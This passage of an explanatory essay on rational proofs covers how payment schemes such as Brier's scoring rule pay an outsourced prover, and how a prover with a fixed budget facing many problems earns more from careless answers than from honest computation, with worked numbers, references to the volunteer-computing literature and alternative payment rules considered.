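# Costly computation and sequential composability in rational delegation

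## What does a rational proof promise?

Rational delegation is the area of theoretical computer science that studies how to pay someone for a computation without redoing it. One party, the *verifier*, has a function f and an input x and wants to know f(x), but has little computing power. Another party, the *prover*, has plenty of computing power and works for money. A *problem* is the job of computing a known function on one input. In a *rational proof*, the verifier sets the payment so that the prover's expected reward is highest when it reports the correct f(x). This relies on the prover wanting to maximize its expected reward.

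This guarantee covers one problem at a time. In *Efficient Rational Proofs for Space Bounded Computations*, Campanelli and Gennaro (2017) describe a weakness they had found two years earlier. A prover with limited computing power and many problems to solve may earn more from many quick wrong answers than from one correct answer. They call the stronger property that removes this incentive *sequential composability*. Both the weakness and the remedy depend on how much the payment scheme pays for a wrong answer.

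### Catching lies and pricing them

Markets for computation already exist. Azar (2014), in *Super-Efficient Rational Proofs*, points to Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people earn money for tasks that are impractical to automate, and to cloud computing, where customers rent time on remote machines. A customer in such a market must be sure the answer is correct without repeating the work, and must decide how to pay for it. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018), in *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, observe that these two problems are closely related, since the right payment scheme would give the provider a reason to compute correctly.

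Researchers have worked on checking since the 1980s, and their main tool is the *interactive proof*. The verifier tosses coins to decide which questions to ask the prover, then accepts or rejects the claim. In Chen and colleagues' version, the verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least 2/3, and no prover can get a false claim accepted with probability above 1/3. The verifier can repeat the conversation and go with the majority result, which makes the chance of error shrink very fast. The guarantee holds even against a prover who is willing to lose money to deceive the verifier.

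But this requires the verifier to do enough work to tell truth from falsehood. Engineers now use short cryptographic certificates for the same purpose, and these leave much of the work to the prover. Campanelli and Datta's *Fiat-Shamir Goes Rational* puts the typical overhead at three or more orders of magnitude on top of the computation itself.

Azar and Micali (2012), in *Rational Proofs*, dropped the assumption that the prover may be malicious. They use the field's traditional names, King Arthur for the verifier and the wizard Merlin for the prover. Merlin is tired of enlightening the king for free and asks for wages. Arthur agrees, and soon sees that he needs to question a paid Merlin much less. He computes a payment from Merlin's messages and a few coin tosses, pays it, and accepts the answer without ever finding out whether it was right. His confidence comes entirely from Merlin's ability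 to compute f(x) and his preference for more money over less. The guarantee does not cover a prover with some other motive, such as a bribe from the customer's competitor that exceeds what lying costs him.

### The definition

Write P for the honest prover, which follows the protocol, V for the verifier, and rew for the reward, a number that V computes from the messages and its own coin tosses. The reward is never negative. P, V and rew form a rational proof for f when two conditions hold on every input x:

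1. After dealing with P, the verifier ends up with f(x).
2. For every other prover P*, E[rew(P*, V)(x)] ≤ E[rew(P, V)(x)], where E is the average over the coin tosses of both parties.

Campanelli and Gennaro used this form in 2015. Two years later they loosened the first condition to allow the honest prover a negligible chance of error, so that the definition would also cover randomized computations. Rewards cannot be negative, so the verifier can withhold payment from a dishonest prover but cannot fine it. The prover therefore puts up no deposit, which Campanelli and Datta count among the model's advantages.

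The second condition has a hole in it. A verifier that paid ten dollars for any answer whatever would satisfy it, since no lie would earn more than the truth. Azar and Micali had closed the hole in 2012 by requiring the correct answer to earn strictly more than any other, but "strictly more" may still mean a billionth of a cent. The useful quantity is the *reward gap*, which goes back to Guo, Hubácek and colleagues (2014), in *Rational arguments*. It is the least expected reward a prover loses by always reporting a wrong answer:

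Δ(x) = min over P* of { E[rew(P, V)(x)] − E[rew(P*, V)(x)] },

where P* ranges over the provers that get f(x) wrong every time. (A rational argument, the subject of their paper, is a rational proof whose guarantee holds only against provers of bounded computing power.)

Provers that are wrong only some of the time need no separate treatment. Suppose a prover errs with probability ε. When it is right, it earns at most what the honest prover earns, and when it is wrong, it earns at least Δ(x) less, so on average it earns at least ε·Δ(x) less than the honest prover. A protocol is therefore a rational proof if the gap Δ(x) is positive on every input x.

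### Counting ones with Brier's rule

The example below is a protocol for counting the ones in a string of n bits. It comes from Azar and Micali's *Super-efficient rational proofs* (2013), and Azar sets it out in full in his 2014 doctoral thesis of the same title.

Let m be the true number of ones in the string and p = m/n their true share. The prover announces a count, and the verifier divides it by n to get a claimed share q. The verifier then picks one of the n positions at random and reads only that bit, regardless of the string's length. The verifier pays the prover 2q(2 − q) if the bit is 1 and 2(1 − q²) if it is 0.

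The bit is 1 with probability p, so the prover's expected reward is

p · 2q(2 − q) + (1 − p) · 2(1 − q²)
= 4pq − 2pq² + 2 − 2q² − 2p + 2pq²
= 2(1 − p + 2pq − q²).

The two terms in pq² cancel. What remains, as a function of q, is a parabola that opens downward and peaks at q = p, where the prover earns 2(1 − p + p²). Subtracting the reward for a general q from the reward at the peak gives the loss from announcing q:

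2(1 − p + p²) − 2(1 − p + 2pq − q²) = 2(p − q)².

Counts are whole numbers, so a wrong count makes q differ from p by at least 1/n, and the prover loses at least 2/n². If the count is off by one, the prover loses exactly that much, so the reward gap is 2/n².

Here is how it works out for a string of 100 bits with 30 ones.

| Announced count | Pay if the bit is 1 | Pay if the bit is 0 | Expected reward | Expected loss |
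|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (correct) | 1.02 | 1.82 | 1.58 | 0 |
| 31 | 1.0478 | 1.8078 | 1.5798 | 0.0002 |
| 50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.40 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

Seven times in ten, the verifier reads a zero and pays 2 to the prover that announces 0, but only 1.82 to the honest prover. The dishonest prover therefore earns more than the honest one on most single occasions, but less on average. "Rational" here means only that a prover maximizes its expected reward and is indifferent to risk.

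The payment formulas come from weather forecasting. A *scoring rule* pays a forecaster an amount that depends on the forecast and on what happened. It is strictly proper if only reporting the true probability maximizes the forecaster's expected pay. *Rational Proofs against Rational Verifiers* (Inasawa and Yasunaga, 2017) traces the study of such rules to Brier. For two outcomes, Brier's rule takes twice the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, subtracts the squares of both probabilities, and subtracts 1. The score lies between −2 and 0, so Azar and Micali add 2 to keep the payment from going negative. Their idea was to treat a count as a forecast, since the share of ones in a string is the probability that a randomly chosen bit is 1. The verifier can sample that event with very little computation.

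In 2012 they had applied the idea to a much harder count, the number of ways to satisfy a logical formula in n variables. There are 2ⁿ candidate assignments, and the verifier tries one at random. The algebra is the same, with 2ⁿ in place of n, so an error of one lowers the prover's expected payment by 2/4ⁿ. With fifty variables, the loss is about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ out of a payment of at most 2. A perfectly rational prover would still report the right number, but it is hard to imagine any other prover doing the work to avoid so small a loss.

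The gap is therefore usually required to be at least one over a polynomial in the input length n, such as 1/n² or 1/n³. The loss from lying has to outweigh what the prover saves by not computing. The verifier can increase that loss by multiplying every payment by some number M, but this also multiplies the total payment by M. Campanelli and Gennaro point out that if the gap is at least one over a polynomial, a polynomial total payment is enough. An exponentially small gap would need an exponentially large payment. Chen and colleagues also want a large gap because real providers may be lazy and ignore small losses. They call it a utility gap and measure it with the maximum payment held constant, since otherwise anyone could make a protocol look better by multiplying the payments.

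A polynomial bound still allows a very small gap and very large payments. For a string of 1,000 bits, the gap under Brier's rule is two millionths. For the smallest error in the count to cost the prover one dollar, the verifier must set M at 500,000, and an honest prover then earns between $750,000 and $1 million.

The arrangement also assumes that the verifier is honest. In the table, an honest announcement of 30 earns 1.02 if the verifier reads a one and 1.82 if it reads a zero, so a verifier trying to pay less would look for a one. Inasawa and Yasunaga found the same kind of weakness in Guo and colleagues' protocol for more complicated functions, and fixed it by having the two parties choose the random positions jointly. Most of the literature assumes an honest verifier. Campanelli and Datta suggest that a smart contract, a program that many computers run together and that releases money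 automatically, could take the verifier's place.

### Circuits and payment by a weak check

For functions that do not reduce so neatly to a forecast, protocols usually work from a *circuit* that computes the function. A circuit is a network of *gates*, each of which takes in a few values and puts out one. An AND gate outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, an addition gate outputs the sum of its inputs, and a threshold gate outputs 1 when at least some set number of its inputs are 1. (The counting protocol above therefore handles any single threshold gate.) Wires carry values from the input bits through the gates to a final output gate, never in a loop. The *size* of the circuit is its number of gates, its *depth* is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, and the *fan-in* of a gate is the number of values it takes in. A gate together with the part of the circuit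 that feeds it is a *subcircuit*.

Counting the ones in eight bits, for instance, takes seven addition gates of fan-in 2. Four gates add the bits in pairs, two add the results, and one produces the total, so the depth is three. When n is a power of two, a tree that counts the ones in n bits this way has n − 1 gates and depth log₂ n.

A circuit gives the verifier something to inspect, so the payment rule can be simpler. The verifier pays a fixed sum R if the prover's work passes a check and nothing if it fails. Azar describes a protocol of this type in which the prover writes down the value of every gate, counting the input bits as gates. The verifier picks one gate at random and checks its value against the values that feed it or, for an input gate, against the actual bit of x. The prover gets $1,000 if they agree and nothing otherwise. In the eight-bit adder, the prover writes fifteen values.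 If all fifteen were consistent, the total would be correct, so a wrong total means that at least one value would fail the check. A prover that reports a wrong total therefore loses at least a fifteenth of R on average.

Campanelli and Gennaro call such a protocol a *weak interactive proof*. It falls far short of the ordinary standard, because a prover with one bad value among a thousand passes the check 999 times in 1,000. A conventional verifier would need about 1,100 checks to catch that prover with probability 2/3. The rational verifier checks once and relies on the prover's expected loss to deter lying. The probability of missing a lie may be as high as 1 − 1/nᵏ, for some fixed k, and the reward gap is still at least R/nᵏ.

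For the counting problem, they also give a weak interactive proof that follows one random path down the tree of additions and catches a wrong total with probability at least 1/n. Its gap is R/n, compared with R/n² for Brier's rule with the same maximum payment. For the thousand-bit string, a fee of roughly a thousand dollars is enough to make any wrong count cost a dollar on average.

The two families also differ in how they reward a bad answer. Under a weak interactive proof, the prover gets the whole fee or nothing, and how often it gets the fee depends on how much of its work passes inspection. Under a scoring rule, Campanelli and Gennaro note, the reward falls only slowly as the announced distribution moves away from the true one. The row for 50 in the table shows an extreme case, where announcing a share of one half pays exactly 1.5 on any string, whichever bit the verifier reads. An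 honest prover never earns more than 2, so a prover can collect at least three quarters of the honest reward without looking at the input.

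## When does a careless answer earn more than a correct one?

Comparing an honest count with an announcement of one half ignores the cost of reading the string. A prover that pays for its own computation may do better with a *careless answer*, one that takes less computation than the honest method needs. Whether the verifier can prevent this by raising the pay depends on how many problems are waiting to be solved.

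### One problem at a time

Start with the *stand-alone* case, in which the prover has a single problem to answer. Its *profit* is the reward it collects minus the cost of its computation. Write R and C for the honest prover's expected reward and cost on some input, and R̃ and C̃ for the expected reward and cost of a prover that takes a shortcut. Honesty is at least as profitable when

R − C ≥ R̃ − C̃, which is the same as R − R̃ ≥ C − C̃.

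In words, the shortcut has to lose at least as much reward as it saves in computation. The definition of a rational proof requires only the much weaker condition that R − R̃ is never negative.

Azar illustrates the danger with a Merlin who pays $1 for each step of his algorithm. If the algorithm takes n^c steps, for some constant c, computing the correct answer costs him $n^c. A default answer such as 0 costs nothing and still earns some reward. He will give the default unless the correct answer's reward exceeds the default's by more than $n^c.

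In the counting protocol, suppose the input is a string of 1,000 bits with 300 ones, so that p = 0.3. Suppose also that each bit the prover reads costs it 1, in the same units as the reward, and that the small effort of answering without reading anything costs 1 too. The honest prover earns 1.58 on average but spends 1,000, while a prover that announces "half" without reading the string earns 1.5 and spends 1.

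A third prover reads 100 positions at random, allowing repeats, and announces the share of ones among them. That share has mean p = 0.3 and variance p(1 − p)/100 = 0.0021. Announcing q instead of p lowers the expected reward by 2(p − q)², so the average loss is twice the variance, or 0.0042. The prover therefore earns about 1.576, which is 99.7 percent of the honest reward, for a tenth of the work.

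At these payments no prover would count honestly, since it would spend 1,000 to earn 1.58. The standard fix is to multiply every payment by a number M. The truth still maximizes the reward, and the condition for honesty becomes M(R − R̃) ≥ C − C̃. A large enough M satisfies this as long as the shortcut earns less reward than the truth. The honest prover breaks even when M reaches 633, but M must be considerably larger to make honesty the best choice.

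| Shortcut | Effort saved | Reward lost before scaling | M that removes the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce "half" | 999 | 0.08 | about 12,500 |
| Sample 100 bits | 900 | 0.0042 | about 214,000 |
| Read 999 bits and take the last to be 0 | 1 | 0.0000006 | about 1.7 million |
| Worst case for a wrong answer | at most 1,000 | 0.000002 | 500 million |

Better shortcuts take a higher M to deter. A sample of k bits takes k units of effort and loses 0.42M/k in reward, while an honest count takes 1,000 units of effort. When M is 214,000, a sample of 100 bits does no better than an honest count, but the prover can take a larger sample instead. A sample of 300 bits takes 300 units of effort and loses about 300 in reward, so it still does better than counting. M has to pass about 595,000 before every sample of this kind does worse. Even then, a prover does better than an honest count if it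 reads all the bits but one and assumes that the last is a zero. Its answer is wrong three times in ten, and only by one, so it loses almost no reward.

A verifier cannot list every shortcut in advance, but it can use the reward gap Δ, the least that a prover loses by always being wrong, and assume that such a prover saves the entire cost C. This gives the multiplier M = C/Δ, as in Campanelli and Gennaro's 2017 paper. In the example, C is 1,000 and Δ is 2/n², or two millionths, so M is 500 million. The honest prover then receives 790 million for work that cost it 1,000.

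The earlier *Sequentially Composable Rational Proofs* (Campanelli and Gennaro, 2015) makes the same repair, with a qualification. A prover that errs with probability ε may lose only ε·Δ, so the argument covers only provers that err with probability above C/(MΔ). For the counting protocol, the paper puts this threshold at n³/M. The line before gives the gap Δ as n², which is a slip, since the paper derives 2/n² a page earlier. With that value and C = n, the threshold is n³/(2M). The paper's figure is off only by a factor of two, so the calculation evidently used the inverse square.

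For 1,000 bits, the corrected threshold is 500 million divided by the multiplier M. Ruling out every prover that errs more than one time in a hundred would require an M of 50 billion. This figure is pessimistic because a prover that is seldom wrong has usually done most of the computation. A prover that counts honestly 99 times in 100 and guesses the other time saves only a hundredth of the computation, so an M of 500 million is enough to deter it. The larger M matters only if the prover has a method that takes little computation and is nearly always exactly right.

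Theorists accept such numbers because they grow only polynomially with the length of the string. Azar multiplies the payments in this protocol by 1,000n², which is a billion for 1,000 bits, so that any lie costs Merlin at least $1,000. He adds that a further polynomial factor could make the loss as large as desired. A real customer can pay only so much, and the 2015 paper notes that this limits M and therefore how rare an error the scheme can deter. If the verifier in the example could pay at most a million, M could not exceed 500,000, and the prover would do best to read only about 460 bits.

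*Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) warns that a prover may "get lazy" and return a default answer when the loss is small. A prover that ignores small losses is not fully rational, unlike the prover that samples 100 bits, which has counted its costs correctly.

### Charging for thought and rationing it

The counting prover is one case of a decision maker whose payoff falls as they compute more. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass built a general theory of such decisions. *I Don't Want to Think about it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) gives an example in which someone must say whether a number is prime. A correct answer wins $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and "pass" wins $1. Many people without a computer would pass on all but the simplest numbers. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) lowers the prize to $2 and keeps the $1 for passing. Traditional game theory treats computation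 as free, so it recommends working out the answer however long the number is. But for long enough numbers, the computers would cost more than the extra dollar a correct answer earns.

In their model, the agent chooses a program instead of an action. A complexity function assigns each program and input a number, which may stand for running time, memory, or the difficulty of thinking of the program. The agent's utility depends on both this complexity and the action that the program outputs. The agent picks the program with the highest expected utility, given its beliefs about how long each program will run and how likely each output is to be right. Counting, sampling and announcing "half" are three such programs. Campanelli and Gennaro say that one could state rational proofs with costly computation in this language.

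One of the 2011 examples closely resembles the sampling shortcut. Nature picks a hidden bit, and the agent receives a series of signals, each of which matches the bit with some fixed probability above one half. The agent pays a little to read each signal and wins a prize for guessing the bit. Suppose that signals are right 70 percent of the time, the prize is $1 and each signal costs 2 cents. An agent that goes with the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time after three signals, 83.7 percent after five and 87.4 percent after seven. Going from three signals to five therefore gains 5.3 cents on average for an extra 4 cents, while going from five to seven gains only 3.7 cents for another 4. An agent that decides in advance how many signals to read will read five.

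Halpern and Pass use the example to explain why people give early evidence too much weight. This apparent bias maximizes utility once the effort of reading is taken into account. A prover that stops after a few hundred bits does so for the same reason.

Their theory assumes that the agent knows the cost of every program and can choose among programs at no cost. This assumption suits players who have had time to learn which methods work. The comparison of honest and careless provers rests on the same assumption, since a prover can take a shortcut only if it knows of one. For "half" the assumption is very mild, because the payment formulas are public.

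*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) traces the two ways of bringing computation into a theory of choice to the economists Ariel Rubinstein and Abraham Neyman. Rubinstein charged agents for computation, while Neyman made it free but limited how much they could do. Calculating profit on a single problem fits Rubinstein's approach, since the prover can do as much work as it likes at a fixed price. Neyman's approach fits a prover with limited hours or machines. The multiplier M works well under Rubinstein's approach but fails under Neyman's.

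### A fixed budget and a queue of problems

The 2015 paper covers the case where the verifier has many problems to hand out. The prover has an *effort budget*, the total amount of computation it can do across all the problems it answers. In the running example the budget is 1,000, just enough for one honest count. Suppose the verifier has a thousand or more strings, each with 1,000 bits of which 300 are ones, and pays for every answer by Brier's rule.

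| Use of the budget | Answers | Reward per answer | Total reward | Total with M = 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every bit | 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 790 million |
| Sample 100 bits | 10 | about 1.576 | about 15.8 | 7.9 billion |
| Announce a random count | 1,000 | 1.333 | 1,333 | 666.5 billion |
| Announce "half" | 1,000 | 1.5 | 1,500 | 750 billion |

Campanelli and Gennaro work out the case of random answers. Their careless prover announces a count m that it draws from 0 to n, with every value equally likely, and so claims the share q = m/n. The average of q is 1/2. The squares of the whole numbers from 0 to n add up to n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6, so the average of q² is (2n + 1)/(6n). Putting both averages into the expected reward, 2(1 − p + 2pq − q²), gives

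2(1 − p + p − (2n + 1)/(6n)) = 2 − (2n + 1)/(3n).

A random answer earns the same amount whatever the true share p. That amount is above 1 for any string longer than one bit and close to 4/3 for long strings. Two random answers therefore earn more than 2, while an honest answer never earns more than 2. The careless prover overtakes the honest one on its second problem, after two units of effort out of a thousand. According to the paper, if cost means time, the careless prover can answer up to n problems while the honest prover solves one.

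Answering "half" does better still, and a prover that knows something about the strings can improve on it. Suppose the bits behave like tosses of a biased coin that comes up 1 three times in ten. A prover that knows this can announce 300 every time and earn 1.58 per string on average, while an exact count earns 1.5804. Over a thousand strings, it earns almost exactly as much as it would by counting honestly, with a thousandth of the effort.

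Raising M does not change the order of the totals, as the last two columns of the table show, because it multiplies them all by the same factor. Each of the four provers spends the same 1,000 units of effort, so subtracting costs does not change the order either. The absolute difference grows with M. Announcing "half" earns about 1,498 more than honest counting when M is 1 and about 749 billion more when M is 500 million.

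With one problem, a prover that announces "half" saves 999 units of effort. Those are worth 999 whatever M is, so a large enough M makes the lost reward outweigh them. With a queue, the prover can spend the same 999 units on 999 more answers, which earn it 1.5M each. The value of the saved effort, which economists call an opportunity cost, now rises in proportion to M, so raising M cannot make the lost reward outweigh it.

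A prover in this position stops comparing profits problem by problem. It has a fixed stock of effort to spend and wants the most reward for each unit. Spending a budget B on honest answers brings in B·R/C, and spending it on careless answers brings in B·R̃/C̃. The careless answers earn more when

R̃/C̃ > R/C, which is the same as R̃/R > C̃/C.

An answer that takes a thousandth of the effort is worth giving if it earns more than a thousandth of the honest reward. Answering "half" earns 95 percent of the honest reward. The reward per unit of effort is 0.00158 for honest counting, about 0.0158 for sampling, and 1.5 for answering "half". The verifier pays nearly the full honest reward for each of a thousand such answers and learns nothing about any of the strings.

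Careless work earns more only when the prover is offered more problems than it can solve honestly, is paid separately for each, and has positive expected pay for careless answers. With two strings waiting and a budget of 1,000, the prover can read 500 bits of each and earn about 3.16, twice what it would get for counting one string and ignoring the other. With ten strings, it reads 100 bits of each. With 200 strings, it could read only five bits of each. Sampling so few bits loses 0.084 per string, slightly more than the 0.08 lost by answering "half" without reading, so the prover may as well read nothing. The answers get worse gradually as the queue grows, and there need be no clear point at which the prover starts cheating.

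The budget must also be a real limit. Suppose the prover could rent as much computing power as it liked, at a price of 1 per bit, and had time to use it before the problems were gone. With M at 500 million, an honest count would earn a profit of about 790 million and answering "half" about 750 million, so it would pay to rent enough machines to count every string. The counterexample therefore depends on extra computation being unavailable or arriving too late. This could happen if there were a deadline, or if rivals took the remaining problems while the prover was still counting. Campanelli and Gennaro have something like the second case in mind, since they describe provers who compete to solve as many tasks as possible.

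### Which protocols have the problem

The 2015 paper says that the problem affects some of the protocols in three earlier papers, Azar and Micali's from 2012 and 2013 and Guo and colleagues' from 2014. A 2017 paper by the same authors is more specific. It adds a fourth, more recent paper, on rational proofs for problems that a parallel computer can solve very quickly, and says that every protocol in the four papers that pays by a scoring rule is affected, because the reward falls too slowly as the answer gets worse.

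The defect is most severe in the oldest protocol, which Azar and Micali designed for counting the assignments that satisfy a logical formula. With fifty variables there are about 10¹⁵ assignments, so a prover that checked them one by one would need about 10¹⁵ steps to earn a single payment of at most 2. In that time, a prover that always answered that half of the assignments satisfy the formula could collect 1.5 on each of 10¹⁵ formulas, if that many were available.

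The shortcut also works on more elaborate circuits. Azar extends the counting protocol to circuits with several layers of threshold gates. The prover announces the share of ones among the inputs to the top gate. The verifier picks one of those inputs at random, runs the same protocol on the subcircuit that produces it, and pays for each layer by Brier's rule. The weights on the layers differ greatly, so that a prover gains nothing by lying about a lower layer to improve its score higher up, but they don't help against a prover that announces one half at every layer. At each layer, Brier's rule pays that prover 1.5 times the weight, whatever value the subcircuit returns, and pays an honest prover at most 2 times the weight. The prover therefore collects at least three quarters of the honest reward without looking at the input, however many layers there are.

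Protocols that pay a fixed fee after a weak check need a separate analysis, and some of them do have sequential composability.

### Volunteers who wanted credit

Campanelli and Gennaro were motivated by *volunteer computing*, in which a scientific project splits a huge calculation into small jobs and sends them to volunteers' home computers. The best-known example is SETI@home, which searched radio telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. Jobs were plentiful, and a volunteer who finished one could ask for another.

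*Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues, 2008) describes how BOINC, the software platform behind SETI@home and similar projects, gave users credit for each unit of work and ranked them on public leaderboards. Nobody could spend the credits, but some users still wrote their own versions of the software to claim more of them. One user's "optimized" program returned results that the official program could not reproduce but that were otherwise indistinguishable from genuine ones. Another version did no computing and returned bogus results. *SETI@home* (2025), a retrospective on that project, also mentions volunteers who tried to get credit for jobs they had not performed. Armin Lenz, a former executive at a commercial distributed-computing company, told The New York Times that offering any kind of incentive will invite cheating.

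These episodes show that some people will sacrifice correctness for volume, even when the reward is only points. They are weaker evidence about rational proofs, because the volunteers were rewarded under a different rule. SETI@home sent each job to two computers and accepted the results only if they agreed, which at first halved the project's useful computing power. *BOINC* (2019) explains that the platform grants credit only for results that pass validation, and that faked results generally fail. A volunteer who sent in nonsense therefore had to get past a check, whereas a prover that announces "half" under Brier's rule does not, because the verifier pays for every answer and never finds out which ones were wrong.

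The two settings are most alike when the answer is easy to guess. Belenkiy and colleagues were planning a system in which a bank would have contractors verify electronic coins. Most coins are valid, so a lazy contractor could report "valid" every time without checking. The same contractor would report "no" when asked whether telescope data contains a signal from alien life. *BOINC* acknowledges this weakness for jobs such as checking whether numbers are prime. When one result is far more common than the others, a cheater who always returns it will usually get credit, because an honest computer working on the same job will usually return it too.

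## Can a different payment rule remove the temptation?

A prover that announces "half" under Brier's rule earns 1.5 for every string, whichever bit the verifier reads. The obvious fix is to subtract 1.5 from every payment, so this answer earns nothing. A verifier could also fine provers for wrong answers, limit how many problems each prover may take, or hire a second prover. The arithmetic below extends the example of the 1,000-bit string with 300 ones and is not from the literature. As before, reading a bit costs 1 and the prover has a budget of 1,000.

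### Subtracting a constant

With a single problem, subtracting a constant from every answer's reward doesn't change which answer is best. Chen and colleagues rely on this when they remark that a protocol may use negative payments to emphasize penalties, since the designer can always shift these payments to be non-negative.

With a queue, the verifier subtracts the constant once for every answer, and a careless prover gives more answers. Honest counting loses 1.5 over the whole budget, while answering "half" a thousand times loses 1,500. If p is the true share of ones and q the announced share, the expected reward becomes

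2(1 − p + 2pq − q²) − 1.5 = 2(p − ½)² − 2(p − q)².

The first term is what an honest count now earns, which is 0.08 when p is 0.3. The second is the penalty for being wrong, which is still small because the subtraction doesn't change it.

| Use of the budget | Answers | Reward per answer | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every bit | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Sample 100 bits | 10 | about 0.076 | about 0.76 |
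| Sample 10 bits | 100 | 0.038 | 3.8 |
| Announce "half" | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

"Half" drops from first place to last, but sampling still earns more than honest counting. Ten answers from samples of 100 bits earn more than nine times as much as one honest count. A sample of k bits earns 0.08 − 0.42/k, and the total over the whole budget peaks at about 47 times the honest reward, when k is 10 or 11.

To make sampling unprofitable with a larger constant while still rewarding an honest count, the verifier would have to know the count already. The constant would have to leave less than about 0.0008 for the honest count here, but the honest reward varies from string to string by more than that. For example, subtracting 1.5792 leaves 0.0008 for counting a string with 300 ones and minus 0.007 for one with 310.

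Even with the smaller subtraction, the prover earns nothing for an honest count of a string with equal numbers of ones and zeros. On the string with 300 ones, the honest prover receives 0.32 when the verifier reads a zero but must pay 0.48 when it reads a one, which happens three times in ten. The definition of a rational proof forbids such negative payments. Economists call this restriction limited liability, meaning the agent never has to pay the principal.

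A prover that dislikes risk would have a further reason to answer "half", since that payment is certain. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the example of an analyst who believes that a project will succeed with probability 0.75. Under a quadratic rule like Brier's, an honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. Reporting one half pays 75 either way, so a sufficiently cautious analyst will report one half. Liu and Saona show how to adjust the payments for one known degree of caution. This restores honest reporting but does not make a full count worth the effort.

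### Reward in proportion to effort

A careless answer is worth giving whenever its share of the honest reward exceeds its share of the honest effort. A payment rule therefore removes the temptation only if a prover that does a tenth of the work gets at most a tenth of the reward, and likewise for every other fraction. Brier's rule does not meet this condition because it gives most of the reward for the first small effort.

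Suppose the prover starts out knowing nothing about the share of ones, so that every share between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the verifier subtracts 1.5 from each payment. After reading k bits and finding s ones, the prover's best estimate of the share is (s + 1)/(k + 2). For a long string, reporting this estimate earns the prover, on average, a fraction k/(k + 2) of what an exact count earns.

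| Bits read per string | Share of honest effort | Share of honest reward | Total over the budget, in honest rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 33% | about 333 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 50% | about 250 |
| 10 | 1% | 83% | about 83 |
| 100 | 10% | 98% | about 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Subtraction does work in one case, when everyone knows that the bits are independent tosses of a coin that comes up 1 three times in ten. The verifier subtracts 1.58, which is what a prover earns on average by announcing 300 without looking. A prover that reads k bits and assumes that three tenths of the rest are ones then earns 0.42k/n² on average. This reward is proportional to k, so a partial count earns no more per bit read than a full one.

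An exact count earns only 0.00042 on average, though, so M must reach about 2.4 million to cover the cost of 1,000. The honest prover would then pay a fine of about 1.3 million three times in ten and receive about 570,000 the rest of the time. If the verifier is slightly wrong about the coin's odds, the resulting change in the average payment is much larger than the reward for counting.

### Scoring rules that reward precision

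Related work studies how to pay forecasters whose information is costly. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) considers an expert who must predict how a coin will land tomorrow, when every bias of the coin is equally likely. Today the expert may flip the coin as often as it likes at a cost of c per flip, deciding after each flip whether to continue. The paper compares scoring rules on a common scale, on which an expert who never flips earns zero and one who knows the bias exactly earns 1 on average, so the comparison already includes a constant shift.

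The best rule minimizes the expected error, which is the expected distance between the forecast and the true bias. When the cost c of each flip is small, this error is proportional to an index that depends only on the rule, multiplied by the fourth root of c. The index is 0.279 for Brier's rule and 0.253 for the best rule, so switching reduces the error by about 9 percent. Because of the fourth root, halving the error under any one rule requires a sixteenfold increase in payments.

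These results concern one forecast by an expert who can buy any number of flips at a fixed price. With a queue of coins and a limited number of flips, the same expert behaves very differently. Neyman and colleagues show that after n flips, one more flip raises the expected reward by about

p(1 − p)R″(p)/(2n²),

where p is the coin's bias and R″(p) measures how sharply the expert's expected reward curves at p. For any reasonably smooth rule, then, the gain from another flip shrinks with the square of the number already made, while the cost per flip stays the same. Under Brier's rule, a hundred flips of one coin earn 0.98 on average, while a single flip of each of a hundred coins earns about 33. Their optimal rule pays about a fifth for the first flip instead of a third, so the hundred single flips still earn about 20.

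Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, allow only two levels of effort, some or none. They keep every payment between 0 and 1 and maximize the difference in expected score between a forecaster who makes the effort and one who doesn't. They don't maximize the score itself, because a rule that paid nearly 1 whatever happened would come close to the maximum. When the forecast is a single number, the best rule has a V-shaped expected reward, lowest at the forecast a person would make without effort. As Liu and Saona point out for their own version, this means that all forecasts on the same side of that point earn the same payment for any given outcome.

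For a counting problem, this would be worse than Brier's rule. The prover needs to know only whether the share of ones is above or below what the verifier expected, and it can usually tell from a few bits. In the coin example, a prover that saw a single flip would earn two thirds of the reward for knowing the bias exactly.

The best rule depends on the objective. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge*, find that quadratic and logarithmic rules each give the strongest incentive to gather information under different assumptions. In their review of the field, Liu and Saona list several quantities that designers maximize or minimize, including the gain from a signal, the precision of a forecast and the principal's own payment. They do not list reward per unit of effort over an endless queue.

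### Paying only for exact answers

An estimate that is off by three earns almost the full reward under Brier's rule. The verifier could instead pay a fixed fee for the exact count and nothing for any other answer. To do that, it would have to compute the count itself or find a reliable way to check the answer.

Even with a perfect check, the answer has to be hard to guess. If the bits are tosses of the three-in-ten coin, a string of 1,000 bits contains exactly 300 ones about 2.75 percent of the time. A prover that always announces 300 would collect about 27 fees from a thousand strings, while honestly counting one string would earn one fee. If all 1,001 possible counts were equally likely, a thousand guesses would also earn about one fee.

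Yes-or-no problems are worse, because a coin toss is right half the time. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) gives the smallest maximum payment that will make an agent work on such a problem when both answers are equally likely and payments cannot be negative. If an effort costing c always reveals the answer, that maximum is 2c. The agent gets 2c for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one and c for saying "don't know". An agent who makes the effort therefore earns a profit of c, the same as one who says "don't know". That is just enough incentive for a single problem, but with a queue of problems the agent can earn c on each one by saying "don't know" without any effort.

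### Fines and deposits

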